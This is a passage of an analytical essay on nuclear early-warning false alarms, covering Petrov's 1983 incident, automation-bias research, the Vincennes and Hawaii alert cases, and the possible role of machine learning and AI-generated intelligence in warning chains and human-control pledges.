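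### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the common account, Petrov stopped the warning from going further. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report it to his superiors. The Arms Control Association gives Petrov's later account that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

Podvig disputes this in his 2025 paper. He writes that the computer automatically sent the alarm to the early-warning army's command centre, and that it apparently went on to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment then followed it up the chain of command. Petrov described people calling him for more information, which Forden and colleagues take as a sign that the General Staff may already have had the warning. If so, Petrov could only advise his superiors not to believe the alarm, because it was too late to withhold it.

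Podvig also thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew that the system was unreliable. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept this one as real, though this proves little by itself because so few Soviet documents are available. The radars provide a stronger argument, because even if Petrov had confirmed the attack, they would have detected nothing when the missiles should have come into view, about 15 minutes before impact.

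Podvig argues that even if everyone had believed the alarm, the Soviet Union would have gone no further than the preliminary command, because a launch order still had to wait for nuclear explosions. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the display had shown hundreds of attacking missiles. By Podvig's account, a larger false alarm might have made the preliminary command more likely, but there would still have been no explosions to justify a launch.

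Chatham House says that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", but it also says that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack rather than on warning. If that was the plan, the false alarm would not easily have led to retaliation.

The PIR Center's article plays down the danger more than Podvig does. It quotes Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, who says that the satellites were still in trial operation and did not yet feed into the control loop. It adds that Petrov's duty was to report an alarm, which a higher centre would check against other sensors. Lata's statement conflicts with the system's formal acceptance for service nine months earlier, though a system can enter service on paper before commanders rely on it. The article is weaker evidence than Podvig's reconstruction because it is openly hostile to Petrov's reputation and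 Lata gave his account by letter in 2020.

The commission's high rank suggests that officials thought this alarm more serious than most. It does not show how close anyone came to acting on the alarm, because the failure of an expensive new system could also have justified an investigation.

Podvig's version is the more convincing one, but several kinds of evidence that could confirm it are missing from the public record:

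- a log showing where the alarm went and when
- testimony from the officers on duty at the higher command centres that night
- the written procedure then in force, including who had to approve an alarm before it went higher
- the commission's report, whose findings are known mainly from the 1993 memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences

Even the records at Serpukhov-15 may be incomplete. In one interview, Petrov said he left the service because he had failed to fill in a record book on time. In others he blamed his wife's poor health or the commission's search for a scapegoat. He also said that rewarding him would have meant punishing others, above all the system's developers. Officers who expect such treatment have little reason to draw attention to the next false alarm.

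In the common account, the Soviet Union's protection that night depended on one officer, Petrov, who was filling in for a colleague. If Podvig is right, Petrov's report was useful, but the error could still have been caught at several later stages. Either way, Petrov rejected the alarm without knowing that sunlight had caused it, and some of his reasons would also have led him to reject a real attack by five missiles.

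Other Soviet officers had made a fatal misjudgement less than four weeks earlier. On 1 September 1983, ground controllers mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed off course for an American surveillance plane. The pilot sent to intercept it reported that its lights were flashing, but the controllers still ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died.

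## When people trust an alarm and when they reject it

Petrov rightly distrusted his computer. Most crews have better reason to trust their equipment than he did, but they may still face a false alarm. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to faulty advice from machines, mostly in simulated cockpits.

### Automation bias, complacency and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or despite, contrary evidence. It is easy to confuse with other responses. Imagine an officer who has a warning computer and a separate radar display:

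| Response | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reports an attack because the computer does, without checking the radar display, which shows nothing |
| Complacency | Stops watching the radar display because the computer has always caught everything on it |
| Justified trust | Reports an attack after finding that the radar display agrees with the computer |
| Alarm fatigue | Dismisses a real alarm because the last fifty were false |
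| Algorithm aversion | Prefers a personal guess to a computer with a better record |

An officer can have good reasons to believe an alarm that turns out to be false, so believing one does not by itself show automation bias. An investigator also has to establish what other evidence the officer had and whether the officer used it.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two groups. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction, which in a warning centre could lead to a false assessment. An omission error is failing to notice something because the machine gave no alert, which could lead staff to miss an attack. Omission errors overlap with complacency, and many researchers count both commission and omission errors as automation bias.

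### Experiments with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a flight simulator with and without a computer that told them what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

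| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 (inferred from the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges and map contradicted every one.

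The aid still raised the average total by five points. Students gained about 11 points on the events it handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If a mistake on one of those 12 had counted more than about 1.8 times as much as any other mistake, the students would have done better without the aid. In missile warning, a mistake made when the computer is wrong could matter far more than that.

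On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer.

Professional pilots also followed false warnings. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine when the alert system falsely reported a fire, according to Aviation Today (2000). The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

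Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An officer's sincere account of checking the evidence is therefore weak proof that the check took place. Investigators need a log of what the display showed and, if possible, what the officer looked at.

People may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported that one of an aircraft's two engines was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose between the two sources 18 times, and the stated reliability of each source varied across the choices.

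The students given the written scenario generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. This supports the first explanation, that people in the simulator had not looked at the evidence. But the students had no joystick to control and no engine fire to deal with, and people under pressure might still discount evidence they have seen.

### Advice from AI

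*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

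People changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate is 20% for those with the least background, peaks at 25% for those with more, and falls to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people who know almost nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

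The rates alone do not establish this, because a change of answer could correct a mistake or introduce one. For people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn also counted how many changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and how many did the opposite. Corrections made up about half of these changes among those with the least background in AI and nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people choose which advice to take.

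Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly did so about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. Trained officers might therefore be better than the public at resisting bad advice, but they might also reject good advice. The experiment cannot show how they would behave in a real emergency, because the participants faced no consequences for mistakes.

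In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an "entirely false" intelligence report about its cargo. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The label is premature because CNN did not establish how the analyst used the AI or what contrary evidence was available.

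Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad analysts have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes this easier, because analysts can feel more confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Commanders who receive such a report cannot take that uncertainty into account.

### How crews respond after many alarms

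If people adjust their trust to a system's record, frequent false alarms should make them slower to act. Lisa Fowlkes of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, raised this concern in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018). She told Congress that a false missile alert in Hawaii was a cry of "wolf" that damaged the credibility of later warnings, but she did not measure how many people would ignore the next alert.

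The American alarms of 1980 show that crews familiar with errors do not always dismiss them. Officers treated the first false numbers, on 28 May, as a passing fault. But on 6 June, three days after a serious false alarm, SAC sent crews to their bombers again within about two minutes of a similar display. The conference of duty officers ended two minutes later, but SAC kept its own alert going for another 13 minutes.

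In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that officers gave too much weight to the faulty display, even though satellite and radar data contradicted it. He partly blames their checklists, which gave them no way to record that they distrusted the system. SAC prepared its bombers even on weak warnings, so the officers may not have believed the display at all, but the delay in ending the alert is harder to justify.

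### Three crews that made the wrong call

Laboratory experiments can control what people know but cannot reproduce the fear of being under attack. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian patrol boats when it detected Iran Air Flight 655 and mistook it for a fighter. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, he found that the crew had misread data from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The first public account, from Admiral William Crowe, contained similar errors, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*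 set against Fogarty's findings:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside it |

Crew members also reported a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the recorded signal was different, and that the crew of a nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

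Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since a crew that had accepted the computer's figures would have known that the aircraft was climbing. People can misread accurate data, especially if they already expect an attack.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Crews did not correct these errors, and established practice encouraged them to rely on the automatic settings.

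This looks more like automation bias, but an individual operator may have been following the unit's normal practice. Replacing that operator would not have removed the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air-defence incidents among its case studies and recommends changing training, design and organisational processes together.

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's state emergency agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change, and one employee thought the threat was real. At 8:07 a.m. that employee sent a false alarm to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people to seek immediate shelter.

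The drill recording included the word "exercise" three times, but also the phrase "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Nicole McGinnis of the FCC told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) that the day supervisor was absent because of confusion about which shift would run the drill. The agency's procedures allowed one person to send a live alert. Since only one employee had mistaken the drill for a real attack, McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert.

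The agency recognised the mistake almost immediately, but it had no procedure for telling the public. The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018), the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) and the Hawaii Free Press give these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:08–8:09 | Staff notice the error and the governor learns of it |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from going to more phones |
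| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts it |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | Staff telephone FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and agree on the type of message |
| 8:31 | An official begins preparing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert system |

The governor's response took longer because he did not know his Twitter password, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The emergency agency said in a statement that it needed authorisation from FEMA, but the discussion took only 45 seconds once staff got through. Most of the 38-minute delay came before that call or while the agency prepared the message. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert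 and the delay.

### The reliability dilemma

Engineers can make false alarms rarer, but crews will then have better reason to believe the few that remain. If they leave the system unreliable, crews will learn to dismiss its warnings, including real ones. The number of false alarms that a crew believes each year is:

believed false alarms = false alarms a year × share that the crew believes

Suppose a crew can judge an alarm only by the system's record, so it treats real and false alarms alike. The figures below are invented.

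| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the crew believes an alarm | 2% | 90% |
| Believed false alarms a year | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Chance of rejecting a real alarm | 98% | 10% |

The reliable system produces one-hundredth as many false alarms, but the number the crew believes falls only by about half. If the crew had believed only 0.5% of the old system's alarms, switching to the reliable system would have raised the number of false alarms they believed from 0.05 to 0.09 a year. The reliable system would still be far less likely to lead to a missed attack.

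This shows that better sensors need to come with another way for crews to recognise false alarms, but it is a poor argument for keeping unreliable equipment. If officers using the reliable system could reject nine out of ten false alarms by checking independent data, they would believe only 0.01 false alarms a year. They would not have to become more suspicious of real alarms, as long as the independent data usually confirmed a real attack.

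A good record is also a poor guide to an unforeseen input. The crew's trust may be reasonable for familiar inputs, such as birds and weather, but unjustified for a new one, and the crew could not tell the difference from the record.

### What might help

Training can reduce automation bias, but the kind matters. In another experiment, Skitka gave some students the usual instructions, told others they must verify the aid's advice, and taught the rest about the errors people make with such aids.

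| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 3.84 |
| Order to verify | 3.31 |
| Lesson about automation errors, with an order to verify | 2.59 |

Only the lesson made a statistically clear difference. Students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed just as many unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help.

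Practice with false alarms might work better than a lesson, but unannounced drills on live equipment are dangerous. In 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and Hawaii's drill led to a false alert to the public. MPR News (2018) reports that Hawaii's agency then stopped its no-notice drills.

Frequent surprise drills could also teach officers to assume that every alarm is a drill. If a real attack comes once a century and a serious false alarm once in ten years, any given alarm has a 9% chance of being real. One realistic surprise drill a month would reduce that chance to about 0.08%. A safer method is to tell crews that they are in a simulator but not whether the simulated attack is real. They could then practise both accepting and rejecting alarms, and instructors could measure how often they accept a false alarm or reject a real one. The FCC gave Hawaii partly similar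 advice, which was to run regular tests in a closed environment and separate test software from live software.

There is some evidence that showing officers the underlying data helps. The students in the written scenario chose sensibly when they could compare both sources and knew how reliable each was. In June 1980, direct satellite and radar data helped officers recognise the false numbers. But the *Vincennes* crew misread available data, and the pilots did not use the other signs of an engine fire. A useful display would put the contradiction next to the alarm so that officers wouldn't have to search for it, for example "satellite: 5 missiles; radar: none, not yet in view". The words "not yet in view" would stop them from treating an early lack of radar detections as proof that the alarm was false.

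A reliability rating is less helpful. The ratings in the written scenario were correct by definition, but designers cannot calculate a correct rating for a cause they have not considered. Petrov's computer rated its false warning as highly reliable. A rating based on known causes could make an unforeseen false alarm more persuasive.

A second person does not necessarily help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either type of error. The experiment might have missed a small benefit because it split both groups among several kinds of training and display. The pairs also shared a display, the aid's instructions and responsibility, so each student could rely on the aid or on their partner.

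A second crew that does not know the first crew's conclusion would be more independent. This might help, since officers on the *Sides* reached a different judgement about the same airliner, but their judgement did not stop the *Vincennes* from firing. A second warning crew would therefore need a direct line to the commander and a deadline for reporting. Both crews could still be wrong if they used the same faulty data. Hawaii's new rule requiring two officers to approve an alert guards against one person's misunderstanding, but it would help less if both officers saw the same convincing false display.

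Evidence on protecting officers who dissent is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. The experiment suggests that the threat of blame is an unreliable way to make people check, but it did not test whether pilots would challenge a warning more readily if they knew nobody would punish them for it.

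Protecting officers from punishment could still affect what they report after they have checked. An officer who expects punishment for rejecting a real alarm, but none for passing on a false one, has a reason to keep doubts private. Commanders could reduce that pressure by judging officers on the evidence they had at the time and by adding the missing option, "I do not trust this display," to the checklist. The checklist would also need to specify what happens next, such as an immediate comparison with data that bypasses the suspect computer, to help the commander determine whether the missiles were real.

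## Machine learning in the warning chain and pledges of human control

The computers behind the false alarms of 1960 to 1995 followed rules that people had written. In machine learning, a program works out its own rule from examples, such as thousands of sensor readings that people have labelled "missile" or "harmless". Engineers have proposed it for sorting tracks, combining data from several sensors and finding equipment that is about to fail. These uses would change the evidence that officers and presidents receive, but none would let a computer launch a weapon.

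### What is in service and what is planned

Missile warning still relies mainly on rule-based software. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, this software identifies a missile's launch and trajectory from sensor data and passes the result to human operators to validate. They count it as AI, so a statement that AI is "already in early warning" may refer to methods that are decades old.

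There is little public evidence for newer methods, and much of it is second-hand. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, collects several American projects and proposals.

| Use | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that detect launches and trajectories | In service | Mishra and Reiner |
| Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD | In use by 2021 | Mishra and Reiner, from a press report |
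| Northrop Grumman software to reduce false missile tracks, for the US Space Force | Under development in 2024; current status unclear | Agahi, from a press report |
| A Pentagon project to link satellite, radar and other intelligence data | Plans announced in September 2026 | Agahi, from a press report |
| Finding faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings | Proposed for early warning | Agahi, from a UN research institute |
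| Comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles | Proposed as a use of AI | Agahi, from an NTI paper |

The last proposal has a precedent in the Cold War, when American satellites compared hot spots with the heat of known Soviet missiles. Pathfinder gives NORAD's operators a shared picture of possible threats, but this does not show that its output goes into the official assessment of a missile attack.

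Mishra and Reiner also expect military AI to combine vast intelligence sources in real time and to plan more independently within four or five years. Their forecast is about command systems in general and is not evidence that any warning centre has such a system.

### How training changes the threat model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To train one for a warning satellite, engineers would collect recordings of hot spots, label each one, and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers matched most of the labels. They would then test it on recordings they had held back.

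A trained classifier's threat model is implicit in the recordings, the labels and the choice of measurements, so nobody has to write down what the satellite may encounter. If the recordings include burning gas wells, the classifier can learn to reject them even if no engineer thought of them, which is an advantage over a written list. But if the recordings include none, there is no written list in which a reviewer could notice the gap. A HAZOP team can discuss what is missing from a specification but not what is missing from a million internal numbers, although it can go through the catalogue of recordings.

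The recordings will also be unbalanced, with many harmless hot spots, some missiles from test launches, and no nuclear attack by hundreds of missiles. Engineers have to simulate such an attack, and the classifier learns the simulator programmers' assumptions about the enemy's engines, timing and flight paths. If the same simulator supplies both the training and the test data, Smith's objection to simulated tests applies to the training as well. A classifier could recognise 99.9% of the simulated attacks and still miss a real one.

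Simulated data can also contain unintended clues to the correct label. Suppose the simulated missiles all appear against cleaner backgrounds than the real recordings of fires and clouds. The classifier may learn to separate clean images from noisy ones, in which case it will score very well on this data but fail to recognize a real missile rising through haze. Engineers can check for this shortcut once they suspect it.

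Training a machine learning model on past data would probably not have prevented the Soviet alarm of September 1983. According to Forden, the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields may have lined up for the first time since the system became operational. If so, there would have been no recordings of sunlight reflected in that alignment to train on. Engineers could have added such recordings after the alarm, much as they changed the real system to filter out reflected sunlight.

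Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI systems often need retraining when their environment changes. A new satellite or a new type of enemy missile would be such a change. Retraining can alter a classifier's outputs even on inputs that the old version handled correctly, so ten years of good performance by one version is weaker evidence of how the next will perform.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

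An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a model was trained. An ordinary classifier has no category for it. Many classifiers give each category a score *s* and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

P(category *i*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / sum of e^*s* over all categories

Suppose a radar classifier has only three categories, missile, satellite and meteor, and gives an echo from something else scores of 6, 2 and 1. The formula assigns a 98% probability to missile. That figure means only that the echo resembles a missile much more than it resembles a satellite or a meteor.

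Engineers can add a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data. For a single measurement *x*, such as the length of a radar echo, the simplest version is:

*z* = |*x* − average in training| / standard deviation in training

The detector flags any input whose *z* exceeds a chosen limit. Image detectors use many measurements at once, often taken from inside the classifier.

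Researchers usually test these detectors on photographs. They measure how often a detector ranks an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a public benchmark, the best methods scored around 95% when the unfamiliar pictures looked very different from the training set, but only around 80% when they looked similar. The second figure is more relevant to early warning, where the dangerous inputs are those that look like missiles.

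Some failures are harder to explain. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely a picture was to belong with the training data. The models gave pictures of house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of photographs they had been trained on. Fang and colleagues later proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in some general settings no learning method can guarantee good detection of every kind of unfamiliar input.

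### The Moon echo as a test

In 1960, Thule's computer reported a missile attack when the radar detected echoes from the rising Moon. A classifier could have rejected them if its training data had included Moon echoes labelled as harmless. Engineers could have collected such echoes without thinking of the Moon, by recording everything the radar picked up for a month. But somebody would still have had to label them correctly, and a technician who trusted the computed distance of 2,000 km would have labelled the Moon as something in near space.

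The choice of measurements matters as much as the examples. The table compares a missile with the Moon, using the earlier illustration of a pulse every 40 milliseconds and assuming each pulse lasts 2 milliseconds.

| Measurement | Missile 2,000 km away | The Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Computed distance | 2,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Computed movement in 10 seconds | 50 km or more | About 2 km or less |
| Length of the echo | About 2 ms | Up to 13.6 ms |
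| Computed distance with a pulse every 41 ms | 2,000 km | 4,850 km |

The Moon's echo is long because the Moon is a sphere with a radius of about 1,740 km. Radio waves that reflect from its edge travel about 3,480 km further in total than those that reflect from its nearest point, and arrive 11.6 milliseconds later.

An anomaly detector would not have needed any recordings of the Moon. If ordinary echoes had an average length of 2 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 0.2, an echo of 13.6 milliseconds would be 58 standard deviations above the average, and any sensible limit would flag it. But the last part of the Moon's echo is faint. If the receiver picked up only the first 2.5 milliseconds, the echo would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and a detector with a limit of 3 would miss it. Lowering the limit to 2.4 would catch the Moon but also flag about one ordinary echo in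 60, assuming that their lengths follow a bell curve.

Neither program would have helped if the radar's software had passed on only a computed distance and a bearing. The Moon would then have had the same values as a missile, and a program can't be trained to distinguish two inputs with identical measurements.

Even a successful detector would have flagged the echo only as unusual. A real attack would also be unusual, because the training data contains none, and a mass attack might be the most unusual input the system ever received. Officers therefore could not assume that an unusual signal was a false alarm.

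The value of a flag depends on how often a real attack would also trigger it. In the earlier illustration, an alarm from one sensor during a crisis had a 27% chance of being real. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the false alarms that reach this stage and 60% of real attacks. A flag then lowers the chance that the alarm is real only to 20%. If the detector flagged just 5% of real attacks, the chance would fall to 2%. Engineers have no real attacks to test the detector on, so they can only estimate the share it would flag from simulated ones.

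### What the software might improve

Supporters of machine learning software in early warning expect fewer false tracks, earlier detection of faults and more time for decisions. Past alarms give a rough idea of how much the first two might help. The table is a judgement about what such software could have done, since nobody has run it on the original data.

| False alarm | Software that sorts tracks | Software that looks for faults |
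|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 1960 | Yes, with the right measurements | No, nothing was broken |
| Lost links, 1961 | No, there were no tracks | Yes, if it monitored the shared switch |
| Solar storm, 1967 | No, there was only interference | Perhaps, if it also had solar data |
| Test data, 1978 and 1979 | No, the data imitated an attack | Yes, if it compared the alarm with live sensors |
| Old rocket body, October 1979 | Probably | No known fault |
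| Faulty chip, 1980 | No, there were no tracks | Yes, if it compared messages with their source data |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Only with recordings of similar light | No, nothing was broken |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No, it flew like a missile | No, nothing was broken |

Agahi writes that Northrop's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. That could help rule out debris and other objects that do not fly like missiles. The software would probably have found, correctly, that the Norwegian rocket resembled a missile in all three respects. Agahi adds that software may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is a threat.

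Sorting tracks would affect the routine workload more, because most of NORAD's routine conferences concerned harmless events or changes to sensors. Software that resolved most of these would give crews more time for the rest, but might also leave them with less practice at recognising harmless causes themselves.

Finding faults looks like the more useful application, but much of it needs no machine learning, as NORAD's ordinary message checks after June 1980 showed. A trained program would help most where the signs of a fault are gradual or scattered, as when a sensor's readings slowly drift. It would need good records to learn from, which NORAD did not have in 1980.

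Faster analysis would save less time than its supporters suggest. In Blair's timetable, satellites detect the missiles at minute 1 and warning teams report at minute 4, so instant analysis would save at most three minutes at that stage, and it could not make the radars detect the missiles any sooner.

A commander might also use those three minutes to ask for an earlier decision. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists at which one panellist argued that slowness can be a safeguard, because talking through human channels gives governments time to calm a crisis. Faster software would therefore reduce the danger only if procedures reserved the saved time for checking the warning.

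### Objections and replies

Critics worry first about confident errors like the 98% missile. Supporters can answer that written rules produce such errors too, as when Petrov's computer gave its false warning the highest reliability rating. But engineers can usually trace a written rule's mistake to a particular line and correct it, whereas after a classifier's mistake they may have to retrain the whole program and test everything again.

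Mishra and Reiner report that security planners have preferred transparent, predictable software that people can verify. They have partly preferred deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Determinism is a weak safeguard here because a trained classifier can also be deterministic once engineers stop changing it, and because a deterministic program can repeat the same error, as Thule's computer would have done each time it miscalculated the Moon's position.

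Deception is a harder problem. An enemy who obtains a copy of the classifier can test thousands of small changes to a decoy or a missile's exhaust until one produces the wrong answer. Someone with access to the training data could also mislabel examples so that the program learns to ignore a particular type of missile. Defenders can guard the data and train the program on deceptive examples, but they have to guess which deceptions to include. A second sensor with separate software is a better defence, because the enemy would have to cause the same error in both at the same moment.

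Combining the sensors' data in one program would weaken that defence. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought that using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites could improve the analysis but might also raise the risk of an accidental error. If officers in 1979 or 1980 had received only a combined score, such as "attack, 94%", they would have had no independent data to check it against.

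A related objection is that the program's assessments are opaque. An officer who must tell a general why the system reports an attack cannot give a useful answer from a million internal numbers. Designers could show the original sensor data next to the program's conclusion, or run the program alongside the old rules so that officers notice when the two disagree. Both remedies are sensible, but they take some of the time the program was supposed to save.

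The case for machine learning is therefore strongest in maintenance and in sorting routine tracks, provided officers can still reach the original data, and weakest where one program would combine everything into a single verdict. The meeting's organisers similarly recommended starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and limited monitoring, and preventing those systems from gradually taking over more sensitive functions.

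### The false report about a Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship, mentioned earlier as a possible case of automation bias, also shows how an opaque assessment can spread. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false report, which warned that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran.

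This was not a nuclear-warning case, because no satellite or radar indicated an attack and nobody was considering a nuclear launch. The Indian Express headline *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* (2026) is misleading on this point, since the only nuclear element was the supposed cargo.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the mistake happened:

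1. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, which had come from a command in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. Military officials received the report and treated it as regular intelligence.
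5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and stopped.

The third step may have done the most damage. It put a doubtful chatbot answer into the format of a normal report, and readers had no sign that it deserved special suspicion. NORAD's line-check message had a similar weakness in 1980 because it used the same format as a real attack warning.

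Officials were able to catch the error because the ship posed no immediate threat, so boarding it could wait while someone reread the report. A president deciding whether to launch on warning might have about seven minutes in total.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but boarding a ship need not lead to war. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

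Officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking information from AI. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express. This matters to early warning because NORAD, by Blair's account, has used strategic intelligence as one of three kinds of evidence for an attack. A false report about an enemy's preparations could make a false alarm from a satellite more believable, even if no AI had processed the satellite's data.

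### What the pledges cover

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear forces mainly by promising human control. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons or the execution of an order, while others might extend to the warning that precedes the decision.

The main American law is Section 1638 of the annual defence act, the *FY2025 NDAA*. The military's own pledge is in STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, which the former Pentagon adviser Peter Hays quotes in full in *On the Precipice* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced a stricter bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

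| Pledge or law | Steps it covers | Does it reach warning and assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Arguably |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, in the US defence act for 2025 | Weapons, the validation of orders, and the execution of a president's decision | No |
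| STRATCOM's statement, 2025 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions | Arguably |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, but it is not binding |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Choosing nuclear targets, and launching or detonating a weapon | Only if the defence secretary adds it |

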